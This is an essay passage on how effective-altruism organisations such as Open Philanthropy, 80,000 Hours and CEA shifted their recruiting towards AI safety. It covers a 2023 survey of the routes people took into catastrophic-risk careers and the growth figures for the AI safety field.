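A general label can become a poor description of the work done under it, as happened with Open Philanthropy's recruiting team. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy said the team wanted more people to work on "longtermist priority projects". After renaming the team, it said the aim was to build a larger community of people "focused on addressing threats to humanity". Open Philanthropy later renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" for a different reason, saying that some people had wrongly thought the programme opposed AI development or technology in general.

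When the organisation became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, it split the recruiting work between a fund for AI and a fund for other catastrophic risks. It said that the team's members and tasks had not changed. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) describes her team's remit as finding people to prevent global catastrophes in general, but says it now focuses mostly on AI. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

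In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It kept its older advice on other problems online but put most of its new effort into AI. Its staff thought AGI might arrive within a few years, and if they were right, the decision is easy to defend. But 80,000 Hours had been one of the main ways people of all kinds got into effective altruism, so the change left other causes with less help from an adviser they had shared.

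CEA, by contrast, said in 2024 through its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, that it would continue to put principles first, teaching people a way of thinking about how to do good without steering the movement towards a single cause. CEA has since reported growth in its programmes and says it has largely moved past talk of the movement's death.

The former grants manager, who worked at CEA again until March 2026, thinks the movement is dying in a different sense. Many experienced members now call themselves only "EA-adjacent", and the manager knew of none who still belonged to a local group. The manager argues that CEA still tries too hard to grow, and that growth favours people who already agree with the movement's usual conclusions. If the real purpose is to find more people for AI safety, it would be more honest to recruit for AI safety directly. These are one person's impressions, formed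 partly among friends, but that person helped run the system.

Recruiting people directly into AI safety has meanwhile become much easier. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. The field now has its own courses, student groups, conferences and shared offices, and its training programmes are expected to take about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. In practice, it has largely made the separation that MacAskill and Barnes asked for, except in its finances. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* names Coefficient Giving as the largest funder in AI safety and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and Coefficient still supports CEA.

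### How people came to AI safety

The best data on the different routes come from a 2023 survey by Bergal's team. They asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four things that had most influenced their careers. Respondents could give any answer. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing came next, at 11%.

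Influences concerned with existential risk in general received fewer mentions. Nick Bostrom's writing and Toby Ord's writing received 12 each and the Future of Humanity Institute nine, for a total of 33, half as many as 80,000 Hours alone. This fits Zabel's remark that few people had come through existential risk by itself. But the categories overlap, because 80,000 Hours was already recommending work on existential risk, and a university group could have been about effective altruism or AI safety.

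The sample was not representative. Bergal's team found some respondents through the very organisations it was assessing, and people who know a funder is asking may think first of what it has funded. She acknowledges both problems. The answers also mostly reflect the years from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT had made much difference. Bergal believes many more people came through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter AI safety straight away.

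Her interviews with people who have done well in the field show that the routes into it can be mixed. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society and made most of his close friends there. Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before the society existed. After somebody gave him Ord's *The Precipice*, he began joining the seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later ran the AI safety society and now works on alignment at OpenAI.

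Of these examples, Wu's story is the closest to what supporters of a general community hope for, because a small group with a broad interest turned a newcomer into a specialist. But Bergal chose her examples because they were successes, and nobody knows how many other students came to the dining hall for a few weeks and then went into unrelated careers.

The more recent figures for direct recruitment also need care. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. As 80,000 Hours points out, many would have joined the field anyway. If, purely for illustration, the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers, which is still impressive for a staff of seven. The total is also surprisingly close to the thousand or so people who were thought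 to be working in the whole field in 2025, so either the field has grown very fast since then or the two counts define a job in AI safety differently.

Some critics doubt that the people counted in these figures have helped. In the discussion of Bergal's article, one reader argued that recruiters who claim credit for people's careers should also accept some blame for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had ties to the same circles. Defenders replied that those circles also produced most of the people who now warn about the companies, and that without those circles the world might face the same technology a little later and with less preparation.
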